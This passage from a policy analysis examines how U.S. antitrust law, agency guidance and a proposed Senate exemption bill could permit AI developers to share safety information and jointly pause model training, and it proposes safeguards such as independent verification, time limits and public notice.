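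It is unclear which agency could order developers to stop training. The administration could instead sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act. An American order also wouldn't settle whether coordination is legal in Europe, where Article 101's prohibition specifically mentions agreements that limit technical development.

### Proposals for a faster answer

DOJ and the FTC could help with most of the safer kinds of coordination without new legislation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, responded to the agencies' inquiry by asking for guidance on AI safety and security, and RAND and several other organisations made similar requests. Guidance would suit incident reports, because researchers could send a warning without waiting for the agencies to reply. A business review letter would be more useful for a joint test of unreleased models,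 because whether the test is legal depends on who sees which information. One expert the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted considered these letters well suited to AI safety but had limited confidence in the current agencies.

Just Security objects that agency reviews often take months. They do under the ordinary procedure, but in 2020 DOJ showed that it could answer a priority request in about a week. Just Security also points out that neither guidance nor a letter stops customers and states from suing, and that objection is harder to answer.

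Members of both parties have therefore proposed an exemption. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would allow companies to exchange information about six serious risks, including AI-assisted weapons and loss of control over AI systems. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training or release of models, if they first notified the head of DOJ's Antitrust Division in writing. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and only to address one of those risks.

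Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that the effort had gained importance during September's debate. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, a source told Bloomberg that lawmakers had already added the proposal to the annual defence bill. It is unclear whether the bill still included the proposal in December.

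The bill would let companies act quickly because they would not have to wait for approval after giving notice. But nobody outside the companies would have to confirm that the danger was real or urgent. In 2020, federal health officials could tell DOJ whether hospitals needed gloves. For AI, the Commerce Department's testing institute could assess the danger. AI Central reports that the institute has completed more than 40 evaluations of leading models. Requiring it to confirm the danger within 48 hours would slow the companies only a little. It would be more of a problem if political appointees could block a confirmation because they disliked the company or its message.

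DOJ's lawyers would also need the institute's technical advice, because challenging a pause could require them to win an argument about AI safety. Under the bill, if the companies prove their good faith and purpose, DOJ can get a court to stop a pause only by showing that the pause would probably increase the covered risks overall. Showing harm to customers would not be enough. DOJ might argue, for instance, that the pause would let a Chinese developer take the lead.

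The companies' motives could be just as hard to judge. Under the bill, an action has an exclusive purpose if at most an insubstantial part of it serves other purposes. A developer whose next model is six months behind would gain commercially from a pause even if it sincerely feared the danger, and its lawyers might worry that a jury would find the commercial purpose substantial. That risk would discourage abuse, but it might also deter the company whose participation mattered most.

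The bill would keep all notices of planned pauses from the public. Secrecy makes sense for the details of a vulnerability, but customers and smaller rivals should know that the largest developers have agreed to slow down. DOJ could immediately publish the companies' names and the scope and length of the pause, and withhold the technical details until the companies had fixed the vulnerability. An earlier version, published as an amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would at least have given notice to the FTC as well.

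Smaller developers could use the exemption, but the bill does not require larger ones to include them. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, all large companies, and SpaceXAI is not among them. Congress could copy the open-membership condition that the European Commission set for Medicines for Europe. For AI, such a rule would have to let small companies receive safety warnings without giving every applicant access to dangerous technical details.

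The bill also has no expiry date and sets no maximum length for a pause. DOJ's 2020 letters lasted a year, which would be a long time in AI because developers can release several models in that time. A 30-day limit on pauses would be more cautious, with each extension requiring a new notice and fresh evidence of danger. Information sharing could reasonably continue for longer, because customers lose little when developers keep warning each other about faults.
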